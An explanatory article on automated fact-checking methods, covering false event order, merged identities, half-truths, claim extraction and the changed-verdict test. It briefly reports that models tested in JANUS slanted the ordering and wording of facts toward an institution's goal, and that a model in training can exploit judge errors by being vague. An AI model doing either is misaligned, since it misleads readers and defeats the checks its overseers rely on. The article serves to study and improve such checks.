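Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 source texts, about half of them transcripts of television series and the rest from books. The sources average about 4,200 words, and each comes with an accurate summary of about 260 words. To produce a misleading version:

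1. GPT-4o mini splits the accurate summary into events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the events.
3. GPT-4o mini writes a new summary one event at a time, under the instruction that each new event happened after those already in the text.

The last step ensures that the new summary conveys a false order of events. An honest writer can also mention events out of order, as in a flashback, but makes clear when they happened.

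Each summary has four misleading versions, at four levels of difficulty. Zheng and colleagues define the levels by counting pairs of events that have swapped places. With n events there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and:

shuffle degree = swapped pairs ÷ all pairs

The shuffle degree sets how hard a false version is to detect: easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) or extreme (0.05 to 0.15). When fewer pairs have changed places, the false story more closely resembles the true one.

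Here is the count for an invented story with four events, which make six pairs:

- A: An engineer reports a crack in a bridge.
- B: The council cuts the repair budget.
- C: A lorry hits the bridge.
- D: The council closes the bridge.

| Order in the text | Swapped pairs | Shuffle degree | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | None | 0 | Accurate |
| B, A, C, D | AB | 0.17 | Between levels |
| C, A, B, D | AC, BC | 0.33 | Hard |
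| D, C, A, B | AC, AD, BC, BD, CD | 0.83 | Easy |

Three swapped pairs give 0.50 and four give 0.67, which also fall between levels. A story with four events can therefore have only easy and hard versions. Five events make ten pairs, which is enough for all four levels.

The levels measure how hard a false order is to notice, not how much harm it does. In the true story, the council cut the budget after being warned. Swapping only A and B makes the council look much less negligent.

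### What the evaluators noticed

Zheng and colleagues measured how well different methods separate accurate summaries from misleading ones. Their score, AUC, is the chance that a method rates a random accurate summary above a random misleading one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
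| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole summary | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than chance, as expected from its design, because it checks each event separately and the accurate and misleading summaries contain the same events. The same model did almost 14 points better when it read the whole summary, so splitting the summary had removed information that the model could partly use.

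GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may well do better at reading whole summaries. A better verifier wouldn't help FActScore much, because it would still check only one event at a time. The test is also limited because all its sources are stories and a language model wrote all the misleading versions, which may differ from what human propagandists write.

### How DoveScore checks the order

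DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It splits a text into *event facts*, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation", and *descriptive facts*, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't matter. A model checks each fact against the source. It then lists the supported events twice, once in the order that the source gives and once in the order that the text gives. If e is the share of facts that are events, then:

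DoveScore = e × (share of events supported) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − e) × (share of descriptions supported)

Suppose the bridge story also contains one true description, that the bridge is 90 years old. Events then make up four of the five facts, so e is 0.8. The order C, A, B, D scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 1, or 73%, while FActScore would give it 100%.

The formula deducts little for small changes in order, even when they matter a lot. A summary that only swaps the engineer's warning and the budget cut scores 87%, while one that keeps the right order but gets the bridge's age wrong scores 80%. In a story with ten events, a single swapped pair lowers the order score by only 2%. This may partly explain why DoveScore did worst at the extreme level, where it scored slightly below GPT-4o mini reading the whole summary.

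On average, DoveScore beat FActScore by almost 15 points but beat whole-text reading by only one. Its main advantage over whole-text reading is that an editor can compare the two lists of events and see which events moved.

DoveScore also doesn't check causes. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) give the example of the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true and neither is an event, so the only error is presenting one as the cause of the other.

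### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee's experiments concern people who share a name. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to an American football coach. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, even though it combines two different men. Adding citations doesn't help, because each one can lead to a page that supports its sentence.

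The D-FActScore paper collected 500 names from Wikipedia that each belong to more than one person, gave models five passages retrieved for each name, and asked for a biography. Its metric, D-FActScore, changes FActScore in two ways. It groups all the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, and it checks each group against only the Wikipedia page that best matches the whole group.

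Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

These models date from 2023, so the table is weak evidence about current ones. It does show that the choice of score can reverse a ranking, since Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama mostly copied sentences from the passages, which made its individual claims accurate, but was worse at telling people apart.

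Rewriting each claim to say which Dick Hanley it means can prevent this error, but only if the rewriter identifies him as the biography does. A rewriter that looks up each fact could produce "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, was born in 1936" and "Dick Hanley, the football coach, died in 1970". Both claims are true and stand alone, but they no longer contain the biography's mistake of presenting the two men as one.

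### Facts that the text leaves out

Unlike the texts about the bridge and Dick Hanley, a half-truth leaves out the material that would reveal the problem. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politician who truthfully says they reduced the national debt by 15%, but omits that it had risen by 20% earlier in the same term. A debt of 100 that rises by 20% and then falls by 15% ends at 102, so the country has more debt than before, although listeners will assume the opposite.

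An earlier system, TRACER, tries to find such omissions. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, describe how it works:

1. It separates the evidence into facts that the claim presents and facts that it leaves out.
2. It infers the conclusion that the speaker wants people to draw.
3. It lists the assumptions behind that conclusion and asks whether the conclusion would survive if each were false.
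4. It looks for omitted facts that bear on the important assumptions, and revises the verdict if they undermine the conclusion.

One claim in their data is "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." HiSS, a standard checker, marked it true because bills had gone up. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies, found that electricity prices had risen faster under Bush, and changed the verdict to "half-true".

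Tang, Wang and Tung tested TRACER on 2,000 political claims that PolitiFact had checked. Adding TRACER to HiSS raised the share of half-truths detected from 38% to 67%. Of the claims it labelled half-true, 55% had that rating from PolitiFact, about the same as with HiSS alone, so a person would still have to review them.

TRACER was given evidence that PolitiFact's journalists had already gathered, which a working fact-checker often doesn't have. The 2026 system, RADAR, can search for evidence itself. One model plays a "Politician" who defends the claim, another plays a "Scientist" who looks for gaps, and a third judges the debate. RADAR's F1 score for half-truths was 61.1 with all of PolitiFact's evidence and 56.5 when it had to search about 42,000 documents. Without the debate, the score after searching was 41.5.

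RADAR scored 23.8 on the nearest category in AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the open web. That category also includes claims with conflicting evidence, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason for caution about omissions that journalists haven't already written up.

*The Warrant Gap* treats omitted context as a separate kind of error because the missing fact may not be in the cited passage. A stricter check of that passage therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

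### Relations that could be stored as claims

Many of these errors lie in the relations between claims. A system can write a relation as a separate claim, but it must do so before splitting the text, based on what a reader would take the text to mean.

| Relation | What the misleading text conveys |
|---|---|
| Order | The council cut the repair budget before the engineer reported the crack. |
| Cause | The lorry caused the crack. |
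| Identity | The Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 is the one who died in 1970. |
| Answer to a question | Okafor found the bridge safe. |
| Implied conclusion | The national debt is lower than at the start of the term. |

A verifier can check each of these relations against evidence, like any other claim. The system should record whether the text states the relation or a model inferred it, so that nobody blames the writer for the model's guess.

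A system needs few claims to store the order of events. For twenty events, 19 claims about neighbouring events cover all 190 pairs, because if A came before B and B before C, then A came before C. Causes can't always be inferred this way, and a text can imply a cause between almost any two events. A system would have to record only causes that the text states or that most readers would infer.

Omitted facts need a different approach because the text contains nothing to extract. *DECOR* (2026) describes an audit that checks how a response treats each unit of information. In its example, a college's advertisement avoids mentioning low enrolment by talking about mentorship. The detector in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact so that a model can compare it with the article. The method in *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) goes further and makes small edits to misleading headlines,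 but an edit can work only if the model has first noticed the omission. No list of omitted facts is complete, so a system has to focus on those that would reverse a reader's likely conclusion.

Emphasis and tone are even harder to turn into claims. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence justifies, whether or not its individual statements are true. When a salesperson describes a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900", the word "just" widens that gap, but no evidence could show that word to be false.

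That example comes from *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), which tested how 12 models and model settings present facts when an institution wants a particular outcome. Each of its 160 scenarios gave three facts for a decision and three against. The models summarised the facts once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as persuading people to invest.

The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. With GPT-5.4, the balance between favourable and unfavourable facts didn't change at all. But every model put favourable facts earlier and worded the facts more favourably, shifting the wording towards the institution's goal by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Models may omit more when they summarise a long report instead of six short facts.

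Giannouris and colleagues could measure these shifts because they had a neutral summary by the same model for comparison. A fact-checker with only the published text has no such baseline, but a model could write a neutral summary of the same sources. An editor could then look for facts that appear much earlier or later in the published version, or in warmer language.

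## Testing whether a claim stands alone well enough

Comparing two versions of a text can reveal slanted wording, and a similar comparison can reveal whether a claim has lost context that it needed. A developer gives a fact-checking system the claim and a fuller version of it, and sees whether the verdict changes. Metropolitansky and Larson proposed this changed-verdict test to replace the usual one, in which a person reads the claim and decides whether it makes sense by itself. Developers can also test whether the source entails the claim. These tests often disagree:

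| Claim | Would a reader understand it alone? | Does the source entail it? | Could more context change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France has a population of 66.8 million (the source excluded the overseas departments) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The court helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount | No | Yes | No |
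| The bacterium was discovered in 1882 | No | Yes | Yes |

### Reading the claims

Two manual audits from 2026 found few problems. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers, which were biographies and short accounts of subjects such as mountains and chemical elements. The readers needed the surrounding text to interpret 13 claims, or 3.2%. One other claim misstated the answer, and the model had missed three claims. With a sample this size, the true share of claims that need the surrounding text could be from about 2% to 5%, and the range is probably wider because the claims came from only 15 answers.

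Kartáč and colleagues checked the claims from 120 passages of veterinary answers and found problems in 11 passages. In five, the meaning had shifted slightly. Three needed further splitting, two had unresolved references such as "it", and one produced an uninformative claim. After they corrected the claims by hand and rescored the passages, the scores of those 11 changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. Other auditors should also correct and rescore, because an error count alone doesn't show how much the errors affect the scores.

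People who judge claims by reading them often disagree, as Choi and colleagues' annotators did. Metropolitansky and Larson add that these judgments don't reflect whether a claim is suitable for fact-checking. A reader can easily see that "she" doesn't name anyone, but can't tell from the claim about Maria Okafor that a dentist has the same name as the engineer.

### Entailment and coverage

In their entailment test, Metropolitansky and Larson told GPT-4o to check every part of a claim against the source text. If, in the source text, John emphasises the importance of communication, the claim that communication is important fails because it doesn't attribute that view to John. The model may ignore an attribution only if it doesn't name a real source, as with a bare citation number.

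A standard entailment model did much worse at this task. When it saw only the source sentence, it didn't label as supported the claim that the programming language Plankalkül "was not implemented until 1998", because the sentence called the language "it". The researchers labelled 80 claims themselves. The standard model's labels differed from theirs on 32 claims when it saw only the sentence and on 12 when it also saw the context. GPT-4o's labels differed on five.

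GPT-4o, the judge, made five errors in 80 cases, or about 6%, but it rejected only about 1% of the claims from Claimify and VeriScore. That error rate is too high to separate two systems that score 99.0% and 99.2%. Three of the five errors were claims that GPT-4o passed but should have failed. For example, one answer said that the Eiffel Tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair and that some critics disliked it, but the claim placed those critics at the fair.

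A system could also get a perfect entailment score by extracting one safe claim from a page and ignoring the rest, so developers need to measure coverage, which is how much of the checkable content the claims include. Metropolitansky and Larson have a model list the details in each sentence, label each one as checkable or not, and look for it in the claims. Suppose one system turns the sentence about the iconic American flag into "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", while another extracts the 50 stars and the 13 stripes. Both systems identify the sentence as containing a fact, but the first keeps the opinion and omits both numbers.

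| System | Claims that the source entails | Checkable details included | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnDScore | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims are faithful, but they omit 44% of the checkable details. DnDScore includes the most details and keeps most of the opinions. The coverage figures may be somewhat too high because they exclude the 19% of sentences where the model and the human annotators disagreed about whether there was anything to check.

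The model that measured coverage also slightly overestimated it. The researchers reviewed 806 of its decisions and disagreed with 25. In 24 of those, the model had counted a detail as covered when the claims didn't contain it. In one case, the claims were "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical". The model marked the statement that music can stimulate the release of dopamine as covered, though it doesn't follow from those claims.

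Huang uses entailment in both directions:

correctness = claims that the original text entails ÷ all claims

completeness = estimated probability that all the claims together support the original text

High scores for correctness and completeness don't guarantee better fact-checking. Huang's largest model for splitting text scored 99.0% for correctness and 93.7% for completeness. But MiniCheck, the best of seven verifiers, had a balanced accuracy of 72.4% when it used that model's claims, compared with 74.7% without splitting. Huang attributes the drop to the rule that a text passes only if all its claims pass, so the claims themselves may not be the cause.

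### John Smith and the podcast

The changed-verdict test directly measures the effect on the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate it with a sentence about an episode of Jane Doe's podcast on electric vehicles, in which Doe's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations."

The claim doesn't specify what kind of regulation it means, though it seems complete because it names a person and a position. A search might find Smith opposing the regulation of AI or healthcare, and the system could then reject the claim even though nothing it found contradicts the sentence about the podcast.

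The test has three steps:

1. A model writes the fullest version of the claim that the context allows. Here it adds that Smith expressed this support in the latest episode of Doe's podcast on electric vehicles. The fuller claim has to entail the original one. If there is nothing to add, the test ends.
2. The system searches for evidence twice, once for each version.
3. A verifier decides whether the evidence supports each version. If the original claim has support, the verifier also checks whether the same evidence supports the fuller claim.

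Let c be the original claim and c_max the fuller one, and let E_c and E_max be the evidence found for each. The symbol ⇒ means "supports", ⇏ means "does not support" and ∧ means "and". For each of the seven possible outcomes, the table gives a hypothetical example of what the searches might find about Smith, and the share of Claimify's claims with that outcome when the system used Google.

| Outcome | Formula | What the searches might find | Share |
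|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c = c_max | No test needed, because the claim already mentions the podcast and its topic | 16.3% |
| 2 | (E_c ⇒ c) ∧ (E_max ⇒ c_max) ∧ (E_c ⇒ c_max) | Both find a transcript of the episode | 47.6% |
| 3 | (E_c ⇒ c) ∧ (E_max ⇒ c_max) ∧ (E_c ⇏ c_max) | The search for c finds Smith backing bank regulation, and the search for c_max finds the transcript | 7.9% |
| 4 | (E_c ⇒ c) ∧ (E_max ⇏ c_max) ∧ (E_c ⇒ c_max) | Only the search for c finds the transcript | 5.8% |
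| 5 | (E_c ⇒ c) ∧ (E_max ⇏ c_max) ∧ (E_c ⇏ c_max) | The search for c finds Smith backing bank regulation, and neither finds the transcript | 6.5% |
| 6 | (E_c ⇏ c) ∧ (E_max ⇒ c_max) | The search for c finds Smith opposing AI regulation, and the search for c_max finds the transcript | 5.0% |
| 7 | (E_c ⇏ c) ∧ (E_max ⇏ c_max) | Neither finds any support | 10.8% |

Metropolitansky and Larson accept outcomes 1, 2, 4 and 7, which together account for 80.6% of the 11,350 claims they tested. Outcome 4 is acceptable because the evidence for the original claim also supports the fuller one. The verdicts on the two versions differ in outcomes 5 and 6, which account for 11.5% of the claims.

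The remaining 7.9%, in outcome 3, have matching verdicts that may rest on the wrong evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence describing someone called Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. The extracted claim is "Miller has been described as an architect." A search for this claim could find a John Miller who designs buildings, while a search for the fuller claim finds Stephen Miller, Trump's adviser. The system would mark both claims as supported, but a user who followed the citation for the shorter one would find the wrong Miller.

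The results hardly depended on the search engine. The Google version ran five queries per claim and the Bing version ran only one, but the Bing version still had 80.5% acceptable outcomes and 12.5% mismatched verdicts. The other three systems had 78.2% to 78.4% acceptable outcomes and 11.9% to 13.0% mismatches, slightly worse than Claimify with Google.

### An answer with 20 claims

If an answer contains 20 claims and 11.5% of them have mismatched verdicts, the average number affected is:

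20 × 0.115 = 2.3

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.115)²⁰ = 0.91, or 91%

Errors in the same answer are probably not independent. If a biography never makes clear which Ann Jansson it is about, many of its claims may fail together, while another biography has no such failures. The average would still be 2.3, but the errors would be concentrated in fewer answers.

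The two kinds of mismatch also affect an answer's score differently. Outcome 5 makes it higher than it would be if the fuller claim were checked, and outcome 6 makes it lower. Across all of Claimify's claims, the difference is only 1.5 percentage points, so an average score can look accurate even though more than one verdict in ten would change.

### How far to trust the 11.5%

The fuller claim asserts more than the original, so it is harder to support. Suppose a search finds Smith calling for stricter rules on electric vehicles, but no page mentions the podcast. The original claim passes and the fuller one fails, even though adding the context hasn't revealed any mistake. Metropolitansky and Larson also told the verifier to reject a statement if any part of it lacked support, which is sensible but makes such failures more likely.

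Outcome 4 gives an idea of how often the search is at fault. The original claim passed while the fuller claim failed on its own evidence in 12.3% of cases (outcomes 4 and 5). In nearly half of these (outcome 4), the search for the fuller claim missed supporting evidence that the search for the original claim had found. Some of the 6.5% in outcome 5 may be similar cases in which both searches missed the evidence. Outcome 3 has the same weakness, because evidence about the right Miller that left out one of the added details would also count against the fuller claim.

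Outcome 6 needs a different explanation. The fuller claim entails the original, so any evidence that supports the fuller claim must also support the original. If the verifier made no mistake, the 5.0% in outcome 6 are claims whose supporting evidence existed, but the search missed it because the original claim lacked details that would have guided the search.

This complicates the John Smith example. If "supports government regulations" means he supports some regulations, the podcast is enough to prove it, and the search misled the system. If it means he supports regulation in general, the sentence about the podcast doesn't entail it, and the claim should have failed the entailment test. The claim about France's population would fail that test too. Metropolitansky and Larson removed such claims before running the changed-verdict test, so the 11.5% doesn't include them.

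"Not supported" can mean that the evidence contradicts the claim, that the evidence doesn't mention it, or that the search returned nothing, so the 11.5% can't show how many verdicts would change from true to false. Metropolitansky and Larson say that is the change that matters.

Some mismatches come from mistakes in the fuller claims. The researchers reviewed 80 attempts to write one and found four errors, three of which added information from outside the text. One claim was that traditional African drums are played with bare hands. The model added a list of six drums, including the talking drum, which people usually play with a stick. That addition could make the fuller claim fail.

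Verdicts can differ even when the wording stays the same. Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o check the same claims against Wikipedia, and the two models disagreed on 8% to 11% of them. That rate may not show how often one model would change its verdict between two versions of a claim, because the study compared two models and half the sample consisted of claims that Gemini had marked wrong. Still, a developer should measure this variation by comparing the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a paraphrase that adds no information. If 4% of verdicts change for the paraphrases and 11% for the fuller claims, missing context can explain at most about seven percentage points.

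The test also misses some problems. The model can add only what it finds in the question, the sentence and the five sentences before it, so it can't use context from a title or an earlier page. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" needs a date, but if the source gives none, the fuller claim is identical to the original and counts as acceptable under outcome 1. Outcome 7 also counts as acceptable, even if better searches would have given the two versions different verdicts.

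Removing Claimify's disambiguation stage did not significantly change the share of acceptable outcomes, which was 80.9% without it and 80.5% with it, but the entailment score fell from 99.0% to 98.3%. This makes sense because a claim that misreads an ambiguous sentence usually fails the entailment test and never reaches the changed-verdict test, so developers need both tests.

### Why 3.2% and 11.5% don't conflict

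Bouchard and colleagues counted claims that a reader couldn't interpret without the surrounding text. Metropolitansky and Larson counted claims whose verdict changed when the context was added. Only the second count could include "John Smith supports government regulations", and only the first would include the claim about the court and the Florida recount. So even if both counts covered the same claims, the 3.2% wouldn't necessarily be part of the 11.5%.

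The texts also differed. Most sentences in a biography or an account of a mountain have the same subject, so naming it in each claim supplies much of the missing context, whereas Copilot's answers covered many kinds of question. The 11.5% also includes search failures and other noise, which don't affect someone reading a list of claims. The gap between the figures therefore isn't the share of bad claims that human readers overlook.

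What a claim must include also depends on how the system checks it. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is clear to a reader, but Bouchard and colleagues found that such claims work badly in a system that turns each claim into a question and compares a model's answers. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, so different answers don't indicate an error. The sentence that lists all her professions leads to a better question. A developer should therefore test claims in the system that will use them.

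### A checklist for auditing claims

1. Read each claim alone, and mark any person, thing, place or date that you can't identify.
2. Compare it with the source and its context. Reject it if it adds a fact, covers more cases, or drops a hedge or a named speaker.
3. Read all the claims from a passage together and look for checkable details that none of them includes.
4. Write a fuller version of the claim using the whole document, including its title and date. Don't add anything from memory.
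5. Search for both versions and compare the verdicts. Record "contradicted" and "not found" separately.
6. If the verdicts differ, remove the added details one at a time to find out which one made the difference, and whether the evidence contradicts it or just doesn't mention it.
7. If the verdicts match, check that the evidence is about the right person or event.
8. If the source lacks a detail that the claim needs, mark the claim as incomplete.

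Steps 5 to 7 take the most work, so an auditor can apply them only to a random sample of claims and to any claim that could cause serious harm.

### How many errors are acceptable

How well a claim must stand alone depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict. These limits are reasonable starting points, but a developer should tighten them where mistakes are dangerous.

| Use | Error to limit | Starting limit |
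|---|---|---|
| Flagging text for review | An unsupported claim passes | 2% of claims |
| Scoring models | Errors favour one model over another | Half the gap between the models' scores |
| Automatic correction or training | A wrong verdict changes a text or a reward | 0.5% of claims |

When text is flagged for review, a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, so a false-alarm rate of 10%, or two claims in a 20-claim answer, may be tolerable. An unsupported claim that passes is worse, because the reviewer may never look at it. Outcome 5, at 6.5%, is above the 2% limit, but an auditor would have to check a sample to find out how many of those claims are wrong.

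A system that flags text should also take into account the worst claim in the text. Bouchard and colleagues found that the lowest confidence score in an answer predicted overall accuracy less well than the average score, but they suggest using it where any unsupported claim could be serious. A person should review the most dangerous claims whatever the system's verdict. Identifying those claims takes careful rating, since Kartáč and colleagues' veterinary experts agreed less about how harmful a claim could be (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether the evidence supported it (0.62).

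**Scoring models.** Errors can change the ranking of models only if they affect some models more than others. Suppose one model leads another by four points, but vague claims raise the first model's score by three points and the second's by one. Two points of the lead then come from the errors, which is already at the limit. Testing more claims reduces random error but not this bias, so the developer should run the changed-verdict test on each model's answers separately.

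For automatic correction or training, the limit is an error rate of 0.5%, at which an answer with 20 claims has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong change. None of the four systems that Metropolitansky and Larson tested comes close to that limit. A developer could reduce the risk by automatically correcting a claim only when the evidence contradicts both the original and the fuller version, and sending other doubtful claims to a person.

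Deleting doubtful claims can also remove a lot of correct information. When Bouchard and colleagues deleted the half of the claims in one model's biographies that had the lowest confidence scores, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, they deleted about 23 false ones and 27 true ones.

During training, a model can learn to exploit errors in the judge's verdicts, for instance by being vague. A judge that works well on familiar text may also fail on new text. Huang's entailment model was right 99% of the time on examples made the same way as its training data, but only 83% and 72% of the time on two standard collections. The developer should repeat the audit on the model's new answers as training continues.

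The audit also has to be large enough. If an auditor checks n randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. The auditor therefore has to check 150 claims without finding an error to show that the rate is below 2%, and 600 to show that it is below 0.5%. The claims should come from many different answers, because errors within one answer often have the same cause.
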